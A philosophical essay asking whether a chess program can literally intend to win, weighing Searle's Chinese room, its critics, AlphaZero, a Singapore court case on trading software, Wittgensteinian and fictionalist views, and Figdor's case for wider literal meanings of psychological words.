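Most of Searle's critics attack the third step, or the use of the room to support it. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett defended what Searle had named the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese although he does not. Searle had mocked the idea that adding "bits of paper" to a man could produce understanding. Dennett answered that a program that could hold such conversations would be enormous, and suggested imagining the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar reply in a 1999 letter to the same magazine, comparing the man to a computer's central processor. Kurzweil wrote that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

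Searle replied that the man could memorise the whole book and do all the work in his head, without the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the size of the system is irrelevant, because neither the man nor the whole system has any way to get from the symbols to what they mean.

McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, accepted Searle's example of a man with a perfect memory but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the man would be doing what computers often do, running one program inside another. McCarthy called the ordinary man Man1 and the personality produced by the memorised rules Man2, and said that only Man2 knows Chinese.

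Suppose that a stranger tells the man in the chess room that he is playing chess and pays him to lose. He now wants to lose, but he will keep winning as long as he follows the book, so the book steers the play towards winning regardless of what he wants. McCarthy could say that Man2 wants to win. Searle would say that there is no Man2, and that whoever wrote the book wanted it to win. The story is consistent with both views, so it cannot show by itself that the program has no aim.

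Paul and Patricia Churchland, in an article published alongside Searle's in *Scientific American*, objected that he had assumed the third step. They imagined someone who shakes a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. That conclusion would be wrong, and perhaps Searle was equally wrong to expect to notice meaning in a small case of symbol handling. Searle replied that physicists can explain how electromagnetic waves cause what light does, whereas symbols considered only as symbols cause nothing except the next step of the program. He thought the third step was a logical truth, so he saw no point in waiting for further research.

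Dennett also questioned what follows from the first step. A program on paper is purely formal, he argued, but once it runs on hardware with the right connections, it can really control an oil refinery, not just simulate controlling one. He thought that if a machine could take over all of a brain's control of a body, Searle's further causal powers would have nothing left to do. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed although they work differently inside. In 1995, in another letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett said he had already shown that all three premises, including the second, are false on the readings Searle's argument needs. Searle had accused him in 1982 of not believing that anyone literally has mental contents of the kind Searle meant.

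So the argument is only as strong as its third step, which the room illustrates but does not prove. People who think the right sort of organisation is enough for a mind will say that Searle looked for a mind in the wrong part of the system. But they also need to explain why organisation is enough, and a chess program's wins do not explain that, since the man in the chess room wins too.

### Could the moves mean something else?

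Searle had a further argument for the third step, which McCarthy thought people could test. Suppose the man in the Chinese room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone looking through the window decides they are stock market predictions. Searle argued that the system has no meaning of its own, because people could interpret the symbols in unlimited ways.

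McCarthy replied that, as codebreakers know, a long text can't be given any meaning we like. If someone replaces each letter of an English message with another letter, a message longer than about 20 letters can generally be read only one way. Suppose we decide that the Chinese character for "dog" means IBM. We may get one sentence to make sense as a stock tip, but that character and all the others we have reinterpreted must keep their new meanings in the next sentence, so the scheme soon breaks down. We could rescue it by adding rules, but they would become about as long as the text. McCarthy challenged Searle to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and invent a language in which it was a stock-market prediction.

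He thought the same holds for beliefs and goals. If one scheme for ascribing them explains a system's varied behaviour, a very different scheme will almost certainly not explain it as well. He considered it optional to add that the system "really has" those goals, but said we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to one another.

This is a good reply to the claim that any interpretation will do, but it does not exclude a different interpretation with exactly the same structure, such as the one about warehouse crates that have to move like chess pieces. Winning is especially easy to reinterpret. Suppose people on an island play by the rules of chess, except that whoever gives checkmate loses. A program that heads for checkmate is trying to win by our rules and to lose by theirs. It would run identically in both places, whereas a human player who moved to the island would find out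 about the rule and change her play. Examining the program might show that it aims at checkmate, but whether that counts as aiming to win depends on what people have agreed to call a win. Searle counted football games among the things that exist only because conscious observers treat them as such, and a chess victory is presumably another.

### Intrinsic, derived and as-if

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle used thirst to distinguish three cases in which people use words for mental states. When he says that he is thirsty, he ascribes to himself a state that he really has, whatever anyone else thinks. This is intrinsic intentionality. A French sentence that means "I am thirsty" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way. This is derived intentionality, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the meaning that language gets from the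 mind. When he says that his lawn is thirsty, the lawn has no such state and only behaves as if it did.

People easily confuse derived and as-if intentionality. Murphy (2014), for example, quotes Searle's example of saying that his carburettor "knows when to enrich the mixture", and treats this as-if knowledge as derived from us. But the engineers only made the carburettor behave as though it knew this, and nobody gave it knowledge in the way that French speakers gave their words meaning.

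When a chess program prints "Nf3", the letters mean a knight move because chess players use them that way, so their meaning is derived. But Searle would compare saying that the program wants to win to saying that a lawn is thirsty. On his account, the programmers' desire to win explains why the machine exists and why it scores checkmate highest, but the machine does not get that desire from them the way a word gets its meaning from its users. Samuel's phrase "derived intentions" suggests that the machine does get something from them. Someone who holds that "the program intends to win" is true only as a statement about people can side with either Searle or Samuel, but should not cite both as if they agreed.

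SIUE's course notes *Searle* also deny that a chess computer has any intentionality of its own, but on the grounds that it is too simple a device. By that reasoning, a more sophisticated program might have intentionality. Searle's argument rules this out because it applies to every program, however complicated.

Searle applied the Chinese room argument to Watson in a 2011 Wall Street Journal article, under a headline that Watson didn't know it had won. He retold the story and added that Watson, like the man in the room, had symbols and rules but no way to get from them to meanings. He summed this up as "Symbols are not meanings." Warthen quotes the article at length in *Just FYI*.

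If Watson did not know that it was on television, it cannot have minded how it looked there, but Ferrucci and his colleagues could. They made Watson hold back from the buzzer when its confidence was low, perhaps partly because they didn't want to look stupid, or just because wrong answers cost money on *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci's sentence therefore makes good sense as a remark about his team, and his shift from "Watson" to "we" fits this reading. The reading works because he was explaining when Watson buzzed, which the team had chosen. The team did not choose Watson's answers, so it would be much harder to explain "Toronto" by something the team wanted.

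### Where people got their own aims

Dennett's best-known reply to this division is that human purposes are derived as well. In a 1987 essay, *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he asked readers to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century and being able to survive until then only by hibernating in a capsule. The capsule will need power and protection for hundreds of years, so you build it into a robot that can move, look for energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, so you let it set its own subsidiary goals, though all its purposes come from your goal of staying alive.

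According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, people are survival machines that natural selection has built for their genes. Dennett concluded that our aims come from natural selection much as the robot's come from you. If the robot's aims are not really its own because they have a source elsewhere, then our aims are not really our own either. Dennett held that people do have real aims, so he inferred that an aim can be real even if it has a source elsewhere.

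A person's intention can derive from someone else's and still be her own. Suppose that a father wants his daughter to become a chess champion, teaches her the game and brings her up to care about winning. Her desire to win comes from his, but she still intends to win when she plays, and nobody would say that only her father does. This answers an objection one might make to comparing programmers with genes and natural selection, which is that programmers have intentions for a program's to derive from, while genes and natural selection have none for ours to derive from.

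This is a serious problem for Samuel, because he argued from the source of the machine's aims. He anticipated a similar objection, writing that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines. Dennett accepts that people are mechanical but denies that this makes their wills illusory. The aim of winning did come from the programmers, but Samuel needs another argument to show that it is not also the program's aim.

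Searle can argue that the chess program has no intention of its own without appealing to where intentions come from. In his 1982 reply to Dennett, he called it a plain empirical fact that some brains cause states with real content. Evolution may explain how brains came to do this, but the thirst they cause is still intrinsic. On this view, a daughter's intention is real because she has a brain, not because of what her father intended, and a chess computer has only a program. The argument from evolution therefore leaves Searle's position roughly as it was after the Chinese room argument.

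### Deep Blue's team

Searle wrote in the 1999 article that the real contest in 1997 was between Kasparov and "a team of engineers and programmers". The machine could follow some lines as far as forty moves ahead. Its makers had chosen the factors it used to score positions, which numbered about 8,000 by IBM's account.

We can say literally that the engineers intended to win. None of them could have beaten Kasparov themselves, but this alone is not much of an objection. They could intend to beat him with a computer, just as a crane driver can intend to lift ten tons with a crane without being able to lift that weight unaided.

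We cannot attribute the aims of individual moves to the programmers and users in the same way. When Deep Blue gave up a pawn to attack, its makers did not know beforehand that it would do so, and they might not have been able to tell whether the sacrifice was sound. Someone who says it gave up the pawn to open a line is not reporting a reason any of them had. Either the machine had that aim or nobody did. Searle would say that nobody did, and that we are describing the result of a calculation as if it were a plan. Samuel should say the same about his checkers program. The drawback is that an annotator who explains the purpose of a computer's move is then not talking about people.

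The club player with a program on her laptop raises another difficulty. Deep Blue's team was present, knew about the match and wanted to win it, but the programmers of her software have never heard of her. She is the program's user, since she started the game, and she is trying to beat it. So when she says "It intends to win", the intention is certainly not the user's. At most, the programmers intended their program to play to win against whoever used it, as a person who sets a mousetrap intends to catch whatever mouse comes along. That intention is real, but it is about what kind of program to make, whereas "It intends to win", said at move twenty, appears to be about this game.

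### Engines that teach themselves

Samuel's program adjusted the weights, but he supplied the list of features to weigh, and Wiener admitted that this list was rigid. Deep Blue's makers supplied a long list too. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a chess program whose makers supplied no such list. They gave it the rules of chess, a search method, and a neural network with random initial settings. They did not give it human games to study or tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn. It then played millions of games against itself.

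After each game, the training procedure recorded the result for each side:

win = +1, draw = 0, loss = −1

It then adjusted the network so that its forecasts for the positions in that game came closer to the recorded result, and the moves it proposed came closer to those the search had ranked highest. After enough repetitions, it played better than any human.

AlphaZero makes it difficult to maintain that nothing comes out of a program that people didn't put in. AlphaZero would give up pieces for a lasting attack, though nobody had programmed it to value such an attack, let alone how highly. Samuel could answer that its style still followed from the rules, the search and the training method, all of which people wrote. That is true, but every theorem follows from its axioms in the same way, and the mathematician who wrote down the axioms may know nothing about the theorem. People can therefore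 put in everything that determines a program's play without intending the play that results.

The programmers did supply the three numbers, however. If they had swapped +1 and −1, the same procedure would have produced a program skilled at getting itself checkmated. Samuel's claim is more plausible for "It intends to win" than for "It intends to trap the bishop", because the aim of winning came from the programmers, while the program learned nearly everything about how to win from training.

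Even the aim of winning belongs only partly to the programmers. AlphaZero played both sides in its training games. The programmers wanted a strong program at the end and had no preference for White or Black in any particular game, so if anything in those games was trying to win as White, it was not a person.

Searle's argument does not depend on who chose a program's rules, so it would make no difference to him that the rules came from training. He discussed neural networks in 1990, when he replaced the Chinese room with a Chinese gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit in a network. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym to learn what the words mean. He added that an ordinary step-by-step computer can carry out any computation that a network can.

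### A court looks for the programmer's mind

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. Quoine ran an online cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a company that traded on it with automatic software. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's software sold Ethereum for Bitcoin in 13 trades, at 10 Bitcoin or slightly less per unit, when the market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,093 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin.

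No person chose to make these trades. Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that placed most of the orders on its own exchange. The program stopped placing new orders for this pair of currencies, and the supply of offers ran down. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum no longer had enough to cover their loans, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price left, which was B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had written nearly all of its software, had programmed it to use a price of 10 Bitcoin if there were too few other offers to calculate from.

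Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts should not stand because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. That defence could succeed only if the court found that B2C2 knew of the mistake, or that it ought to have known and had behaved unconscionably. But B2C2's people were not involved when the trades took place, and its software had no knowledge in the relevant sense.

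The trial judge had compared the software with a kitchen blender. If we want to know what someone meant to do with a blender, we ask the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. With trading software, he reasoned, the person who switches it on does not determine what it does, so we should ask what the programmer knew and intended when writing it. Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They asked whether Boonen had written the program when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They also considered knowledge and intention up to the moment of the contract, because otherwise a programmer or operator who discovered a mistake later could leave the program running and profit from it.

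They found that Boonen had neither the knowledge nor the motive. He lowered the emergency price twice, from a very high figure to 50 and then to 10. He chose it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he never saw a real possibility that anyone would buy at that price. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. Quoine lost on the contract claim but won a separate point about whether it held the Bitcoin on trust.

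Lord Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought it artificial to decide the matter by what Boonen had foreseen long before the trades, and proposed to ask what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had given the answer himself when he saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority said that this showed only what he thought afterwards. Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 had recognised the error at once and nobody else had yet relied on them.

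The judges therefore disagreed about whether to consider what Boonen had thought while programming or what a trader would have thought while watching. None of them looked for an intention in the software, but this is weak evidence that it had none, because they needed a person's knowledge to apply the law of mistake. The case does show that following Samuel's advice and looking for a human intention behind the particular trades turns up only a general policy, as it does for Deep Blue's particular moves. Boonen had intended the software to offer that price in an emergency, but he had not intended the windfall.

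The majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It added that such a program does just what it was programmed to do and cannot develop its own responses. The trial judge had suggested that the law might have to change for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". But a deterministic program can give outputs that no programmer chose. A trained network, for example, can always give the same output for the same input if its makers stop the training and fix the settings of its search. If such a network had set B2C2's price, its programmers could have explained why they wanted a profitable trader, but they might not have known why the price was 10 Bitcoin.

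## The case that it is a figure of speech, a pretence or a misuse of words

Suppose an annotator writes that a program "sacrificed the knight in order to open the king's file". The program has cleared the pawns from the file, or column of squares, where the enemy king stands, so that a rook can attack along it. As with Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice, no programmer had this purpose in mind, and if the program had no purpose either, the sentence is not literally true of anyone. Many people would accept this and say that the annotator is speaking figuratively, pretending or misusing the words. But annotators can get such sentences wrong. The program may have given up the knight to lure the king forward, or it may just have blundered. Anyone who denies that the sentence is literal still has to explain how such descriptions can be right in some cases and wrong in others.

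### Babbage's engine

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the 1820s and 1830s, already had to choose words for what a calculating machine does. His Analytical Engine kept each digit of a number on its own wheel, and he was trying to speed up carrying. Here is one of his sums:

```
  123456
+ 346601
--------
  469057   columns added, with a 1 still to carry to the 9
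  460057   the 9 becomes 0, which leaves another 1 to carry
  470057   the 6 becomes 7
```

Adding two numbers took nine units of time, and each carry took one more. With 40 digits there could be 39 carries in a row, so the addition could take 48 units. Babbage wanted the mechanism to "foresee" that a 1 arriving at a 9 would cause another carry, so that it could make both at once. He eventually designed a mechanism that made all the carries in a single unit.

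Babbage added a footnote to the word "foresee" in an 1837 manuscript, printed in *Works of Babbage*. He wrote that the analogy between the machine's acts and those of the mind had "almost forced upon me the figurative employment of the same terms". He kept the terms because they were convenient and expressive, and the alternative was long-winded description. By "the engine knows", he meant that one of several possible results had occurred and had changed the arrangement of the parts, compelling the engine to continue as its designer had laid down.

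Babbage's associates were less consistent. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, who wrote up Babbage's lectures on the engine, called it an automaton and not a thinking being. Ada Lovelace, who translated his article, qualified this because the engine could "feel about" to discover which of several things had happened. Green, in *Was Babbage's Analytical Engine an Instrument of Psychological Research?*, considers whether Babbage privately agreed with her. He might have had reason to keep quiet, since it would have been professionally foolish in early Victorian England to say that the mind was a mechanism. But Green finds no good reason to think that Babbage was hiding such a belief, and concludes that the mental words were shorthand.

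Babbage also wrote, in his 1864 memoir *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*, that the engine would ring a bell and stop when it "wanted" a logarithm. An attendant would bring a punched card, and the engine would subtract the number on the card from the number needed. If the result was not zero, it would ring a louder bell. "Wanted" may mean only "needed" here, as when people say that a plant wants water, and Babbage used "requires" for the same thing a little later. But "want" can't mean "need" in Ferrucci's remark that Watson "doesn't want to look stupid".

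### The charge of misuse

Babbage knew that he was stretching the words, but Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that people who seriously apply such words to machines may fail to say anything clear. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he wrote that we can say that something has sensations, sees or is conscious only if it is a living human being or resembles or behaves like one. He said much the same about thinking. In his view, "a machine cannot think" is a statement about how we use the word "think" rather than a discovery about machines.

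His reasons depend on what he called criteria. A falling barometer is a sign of rain because people found from experience that rain tends to follow. Groaning and clutching one's leg are more closely related to pain. Children learn the word "pain" from people who behave in these ways, so nobody first identified pain and then found out that it goes with groaning. The behaviour doesn't prove that someone is in pain, because she may be acting, but anyone who couldn't see why it counts as evidence would not understand the word. Wittgenstein's example for intention was a cat stalking a bird. People also announce what they are going to do, prepare for it, and get annoyed when someone stops them. If "intends" gets its meaning from behaviour like this, it has no clear use for something that could not behave in any of these ways.

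The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett used this argument against brain scientists in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). Scientists often write that the brain decides, believes or interprets. Bennett and Hacker answered that the person decides, and needs a brain to do so, but that nothing a brain does would count as hesitating or making up its mind. They used the term "mereological fallacy" for ascribing to a part of an animal what makes sense only for the whole. They did not object to saying that animals want things, since animals behave like us in many of the relevant ways.

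The same complaint applies to some talk about chess engines, such as the remark that an evaluation function likes knights. But it applies less easily to "the program intends to win", because a laptop running a chess program, unlike a person's brain, is not part of an animal to which we should have ascribed the intention instead. Hacker therefore needs the argument about criteria to show that the sentence is a misuse of words.

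Hacker's argument about machines relies on the difference between following a rule and merely producing what the rule requires. Someone who follows the rules of arithmetic can notice a slip, explain a step and justify her answer. A calculator gives the right answer without doing any of this, and a faster calculator is no closer to doing it. He also thinks that words like "think" and "want" belong to creatures with a much wider range of abilities and concerns, because the other things a creature does give these words their sense. This is almost the opposite of McCarthy's policy of ascribing mental qualities one at a time.

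It is hard to say how much like us a thing has to be to count as intending something. A chess engine attacking a king has something in common with the cat. When the king moves away, the engine changes its attack, and when one line is blocked, it searches for another. But it does not get hungry, lose interest or sulk. Wittgenstein gave no rule for weighing the similarities against the differences, and he may have thought there could not be one.

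Language models make this more pressing, because they can announce a plan, explain it and apologise when it fails. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws partly on Wittgenstein to argue that attributing agency to them is a category mistake. On this account, agency depends on having a standing among people who can challenge a system, hold it to its commitments and make it bear the consequences. Fenoglio says that no behavioural evidence could establish this standing, so the argument does not require counting behavioural likenesses, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it to machines. As a test for intention, this seems too strict, because it would exclude Wittgenstein's cat, which intends to catch the bird but cannot be held to commitments.

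Two annotators might disagree about why the program gave up the knight, one saying that it did so to open the king's file and the other that it did so to lure the king forward. If both are misusing words so badly that they say nothing, neither can be right. Yet they could make progress by setting up similar positions in which the file opens but the king stays where it is, and seeing whether the program still gives up the knight. Their sentences must have some meaning for this test to be relevant.

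Wittgenstein noted that children say a doll is in pain, and he called this a secondary use of the word, not a mistake. Someone who shares his view can let the annotators talk as they like and object only when a person uses "it wants to win" to explain how the program plays so well. But we then need an account of what the secondary use conveys to decide which annotator is right.

### Saying it without mental words

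If "in order to" is a metaphor, we can ask for a paraphrase, as Babbage gave one for "knows". The simplest is about chess and mentions neither minds nor machinery:

(1) The program gave up its knight, this opened the king's file, and the open file made the sacrifice worthwhile.

This does not work. A program that picks moves at random might choose the same strong move. Then (1) would be true, but nobody who knew how the program worked would say that it gave up the knight in order to open the file. Another program might miscalculate because Black has a defence just beyond the end of its search. Then (1) would be false, but an annotator could still correctly say that the program gave up the knight in order to open the file and that this was a mistake.

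The paraphrase therefore has to include how the program chose the move:

(2) The program gave the sacrifice its highest score, and would not have done so if the file had stayed closed.

With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

```
Sacrifice, and the file opens ............ +1.50
Best quiet move .......................... +0.40
Sacrifice, but the file stays closed ..... -2.00
```

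Closing the file drops the sacrifice below the quiet move, so the annotator is right. If the sacrifice had still scored +1.30 with the file closed, and had dropped only when the king could stay at home, the rival annotator would be right. Statement (2) is false of the random program because that program does not score moves. It is true of the program that miscalculates, because it depends on the program's own score and not on whether the sacrifice works. We can treat "sacrificed" in the same way, because chess players don't call it a sacrifice when someone overlooks that her knight can be taken. The program sacrificed the knight only if its search included the capture.

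You cannot always close a file without changing something else in the position. An extra pawn that blocks the file may also shield the king or attack a bishop. McCarthy had the same problem with his test for deliberate action. Sometimes the open file and the exposed king will both be needed, and the annotators will have been wrong to treat them as alternatives.

One could also object that "score" and "search" are themselves mental words. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about such labels in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, especially himself. McDermott said the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of what understanding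 involves. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage, which the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had quoted in an essay.

Paraphrase (2) passes this test. We can say that G0034 gave one move a larger number than the rest, that the machine plays the move with the largest number, and that the number would have been smaller if the file had stayed closed. None of this depends on what the word "score" suggests. Naming the value of checkmate "INTENTION", or renaming it, would not show whether the program intends anything. McDermott also differs from Hacker here, because by saying "until proven innocent" he allowed that a program could earn the label if it did enough.

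Paraphrase (2) cannot cover everything that people describe with the same sentence. It does not apply to a human grandmaster, who assigns no such numbers, or to a program that works in a way nobody has yet invented. A reader can also understand the annotator without knowing how engines choose their moves. We could write a separate paraphrase for each kind of player, but the players might have in common only that each played like someone giving up a knight to open a file.

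The philosopher Stephen Yablo has suggested that some metaphors have no literal paraphrase. Toon, in *Fictionalism and the folk*, quotes his example of angry clouds, which may share nothing except that "angry" would be the natural word if we were going to attribute emotions to clouds. Babbage kept his mental words because the alternatives were long. If Yablo is right, some speakers have a better reason to keep theirs, because no literal phrase picks out the same things. An annotator who cannot paraphrase her sentence may therefore still have meant it as a metaphor.

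A paraphrase may also leave out the metaphor's false suggestions. "It intends to win" suggests a player who would mind losing. For a classical program, we could say instead that it scores checkmate above everything else and keeps choosing moves by those scores whatever its opponent does. Someone who feels that this omits the main point probably meant "intends" as more than a metaphor for how the program chooses moves.

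### Minds as useful fictions

A person can tell someone a fact by pretending, without having a paraphrase ready. Toon, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, bases his account of how this works on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Children playing with a doll follow rules such as "if the doll's eyes are closed, the baby is asleep". Walton calls the doll a prop. When Anna says "She's sleeping now!", she pretends to report on a baby, but she also actually asserts that the doll's eyes are closed. If they are open, she is wrong, even if none of the other children has noticed.

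The children in that game care about the baby, but adults often play a similar game because they care about the prop. Walton's example is saying that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The pretence is a memorable way of saying where Crotone is, and the speaker has no interest in the boot itself.

Toon proposes that all ordinary talk about beliefs and desires works like this, including talk about people. If Ruth says that John believes planes can fly, she pretends that he has an inner state with that content. By doing so, she asserts that John is in some condition that makes this the right thing to pretend. Toon told Mölder (2023, *Inner World as a Useful Fiction*) that he counts intentions and decisions among the fictions, but not sensations such as pain.

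By this account, the annotator pretends that the program is a player who had a reason for giving up the knight. She also asserts that facts about the program and its moves make this the right reason to pretend it had. She is wrong if it is not the right reason, just as Anna is wrong if the doll's eyes are open. Toon can therefore explain what makes the sentence right, although he admits that the rules of the game are very hard to state.

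Toon treats "she intends to win", said of a human chess player, as a useful fiction too. His view therefore does not support the claim that the program's intentions are a pretence while its human opponent's are real. A person could be a fictionalist about machines alone, but would then need a separate argument that people's intentions are real.

The account is also close to Dennett's, since both would judge the annotator's sentence by whether it makes good sense of what the program does. They differ over what the words mean. Toon thinks that "John believes that planes can fly" means that there is a particular state inside John's head, with certain causes and effects. The sentence would be false if Ruth asserted it outright, so Toon says that she doesn't. Dennett thinks the words require no such state, so he can accept that she asserts it. Two people could disagree in this way even if they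 agreed about every move a program will make and everything in its code.

Toon supports his reading by pointing out that it seems silly to ask whether a belief is on the left or right side of someone's skull, just as it is silly to ask which shoulder has the chip on it. This argument works less well for a chess program, because it is not silly to ask where the program's aim of winning is. A programmer can answer by pointing to the line of code that gives checkmate its score, though she may be wrong to call that an aim.

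An obvious objection is that people who attribute beliefs and desires don't feel as if they are pretending. Toon acknowledges this, and also that his view depends on a disputed theory of meaning. *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia* argues against Toon's later book that people talked about the states we call mental long before they had a concept of the mind, and in many places where they had none. If so, someone could say that a person or a chess program "wants the pawn" without picturing a private inner world or pretending that there is one.

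The pretence account is more plausible when people talk to machines. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) discusses Fintan Mallory's proposal that people who converse with chatbots are engaged in make-believe rather than deluded. The paper adds that we sometimes use a pretence to direct attention to the world, as when we use the hunter Orion to point out a part of the sky. A chess player does something similar when she says that the engine "wants" a knight on a certain square and then puts her own knight there in her next game. She hardly cares whether the engine wanted anything, because she is interested in the square.

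### Robots as depictions

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) proposed that people take robot tutors, receptionists and companions to be depictions of agents, as they do with puppets and actors in films. On their account, this is why people talk to a robot as if it were an agent even though they know it is a machine. A film audience can see Leonardo DiCaprio and respond to the character he is playing, and someone who greets a robot receptionist can likewise see the machine and respond to the character it depicts.

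The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. In one of them, *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) objected that Clark and Fischer had not separated the claim that robots are depictions from the claim that people think of them as depictions. The first is for philosophers to assess, while psychologists have to test the second. Either could be true without the other. For example, a puppet still depicts an animal even if a child treats it as a real one.

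Other critics doubted the psychological claim that people treat robots as depictions. Some said that people absorbed in dealing with a robot treat it as an actual agent, whatever they say afterwards. Others thought that general habits of thought could explain people's behaviour, since people respond in similar ways when nothing is being depicted. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, argued that people may be unable to tell whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, so their reports could be incomplete or wrong. This is a problem for the suggestion that we can find out how someone means "it intends to win" by asking her.

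*Who's there?* raised a different objection, that all social interaction involves depicting roles. A waiter presents the character of a waiter, and his customers respond to it. If this is right, responding to a robot as a depiction does not set it apart from human beings or show that there is nobody behind the role.

Clark and Fischer's proposal concerns social robots, and it fits a bare chess engine less well because the engine has no face or voice. Some chess websites add a portrait and a name, but a language model can play a character far more fully. The engine also differs from a ventriloquist's dummy, which only appears to talk, because when the engine captures a pawn, the capture counts in the tournament. If spectators imagine a player behind the moves, that player and the engine make the same moves in the same game, and the only difference is that the imagined player has a reason for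 them.

A novelist can decide why a character gave up her knight, but nobody has written a reason for the player whom the spectators imagine. The spectators might choose the reason a sensible player would most likely have had, as Dennett would. If several reasons fit the moves equally well, they can run the engine on altered positions, as the two annotators could, and see which change makes it keep the knight. What they should pretend then depends on a fact about the engine. Someone who accepts this can still call the reason a fiction, whereas Figdor would look for a wider literal meaning. But anyone who calls it a fiction has to say what more the engine would need for the reason to be its own.

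## The case that the words have a wider literal meaning

A container ship literally sails, although it has no sails. People kept the word when steam engines replaced the wind, and it now covers both kinds of ship. Perhaps "intends" has widened to cover chess programs in the same way, or soon will. Several well-known writers have thought that once we know how a machine works, all that remains is to choose which words to use. Carrie Figdor thinks instead that there is something to discover, because many psychological words never applied only to people.

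### Leaving it to usage

In a 1950 article, the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think and then set the question aside. He wrote that trying to answer it from the ordinary use of words would lead to something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. Fossa's *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension* discusses this remark together with Turing's better-known prediction that, by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

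Turing expected opinion to change along with the use of words, but he did not say that the new usage would make it true that machines think. He thought the question worth investigating was whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation, which we can find out without deciding whether to call it thinking.

His forecast was at least too early. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "inflationists", who hold that some everyday psychological descriptions of language models are warranted, from "deflationists", who hold that none are. People who say that a machine thinks can still expect deflationists to contradict them. Chess players have long been able to say, without being contradicted, that a program wants the centre, but perhaps only because nobody thought they meant it literally. A lack of contradiction therefore does not show that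 a word's meaning has widened.

In *Robots*, Hilary Putnam (1964) imagined a robot whose psychology matches a person's. Its inner states relate to one another, to what it perceives and to what it does just as ours do, but it is made of different material. Putnam argued that neither the facts about such a robot nor the existing rules of English settle whether it is conscious. He concluded that we have to decide the question rather than discover the answer, and that this means deciding whether to treat such robots as members of our linguistic community. He preferred to include them, and thought it as silly to discriminate against robots for their hard bodies as against people for their dark skin.

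Putnam's argument applies only once we know that the robot's psychology matches ours. Deep Blue's did not, since it had no state that played the role of boredom or of hoping to be home for dinner. Someone could therefore agree that the robot's consciousness is a matter for us to decide and still think it a fact that Deep Blue lacked whatever intending requires.

In *Powers and Prospects* (1996), the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that asking whether a computer is playing chess is like asking whether aeroplanes fly, since both are questions about whether to extend a common word. He added that fooling people into mistaking a submarine for a whale would not show that submarines really swim. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had also used the example of a submarine in 1984, to dismiss the question of whether machines can think. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, while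 Russian speakers use one verb, *plyt'*, for both swimmers and ships, though both groups know the same facts about submarines.

Chomsky found a chess program's victory over a grandmaster about as interesting as a bulldozer's victory over a weightlifter. He thought the real questions were about how human minds work, and that chess programs did little to answer them.

The submarine comparison is convincing because we can describe everything a submarine does in the water without using the word "swim", and nobody suspects we have left something out. People do suspect this about "intend". If Searle is right, for example, brains and programs differ in a way that no choice of words could change. Chomsky's comparison shows what the question would be like if Searle were wrong, but it gives no reason to think he is.

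### Planets rotate but do not pirouette

Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, starts from sentences in scientific journals. In these, four-month-old infants "prefer" moving displays that resemble a person walking, and one type of neuron "prefers" inputs at frequencies that match its own. Other papers report that plants decide and bacteria communicate. Figdor argues that we should take all these sentences literally unless someone gives us a good reason not to.

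Figdor's argument depends on a difference between specific and general verbs. "The earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor, because the meaning of "pirouette" includes being a ballet dancer. But the earth literally rotates, just as a pirouetting dancer does. More general verbs tend to carry less information about who or what is acting. Figdor reasons that if psychological verbs were only for people, they should behave like "pirouette", and many do not. "Idolise" may be restricted to people, but "like" does not seem to be. In WordNet, a large database of English words, the two most common senses of "prefer" are about liking and choosing, and neither definition mentions human beings.

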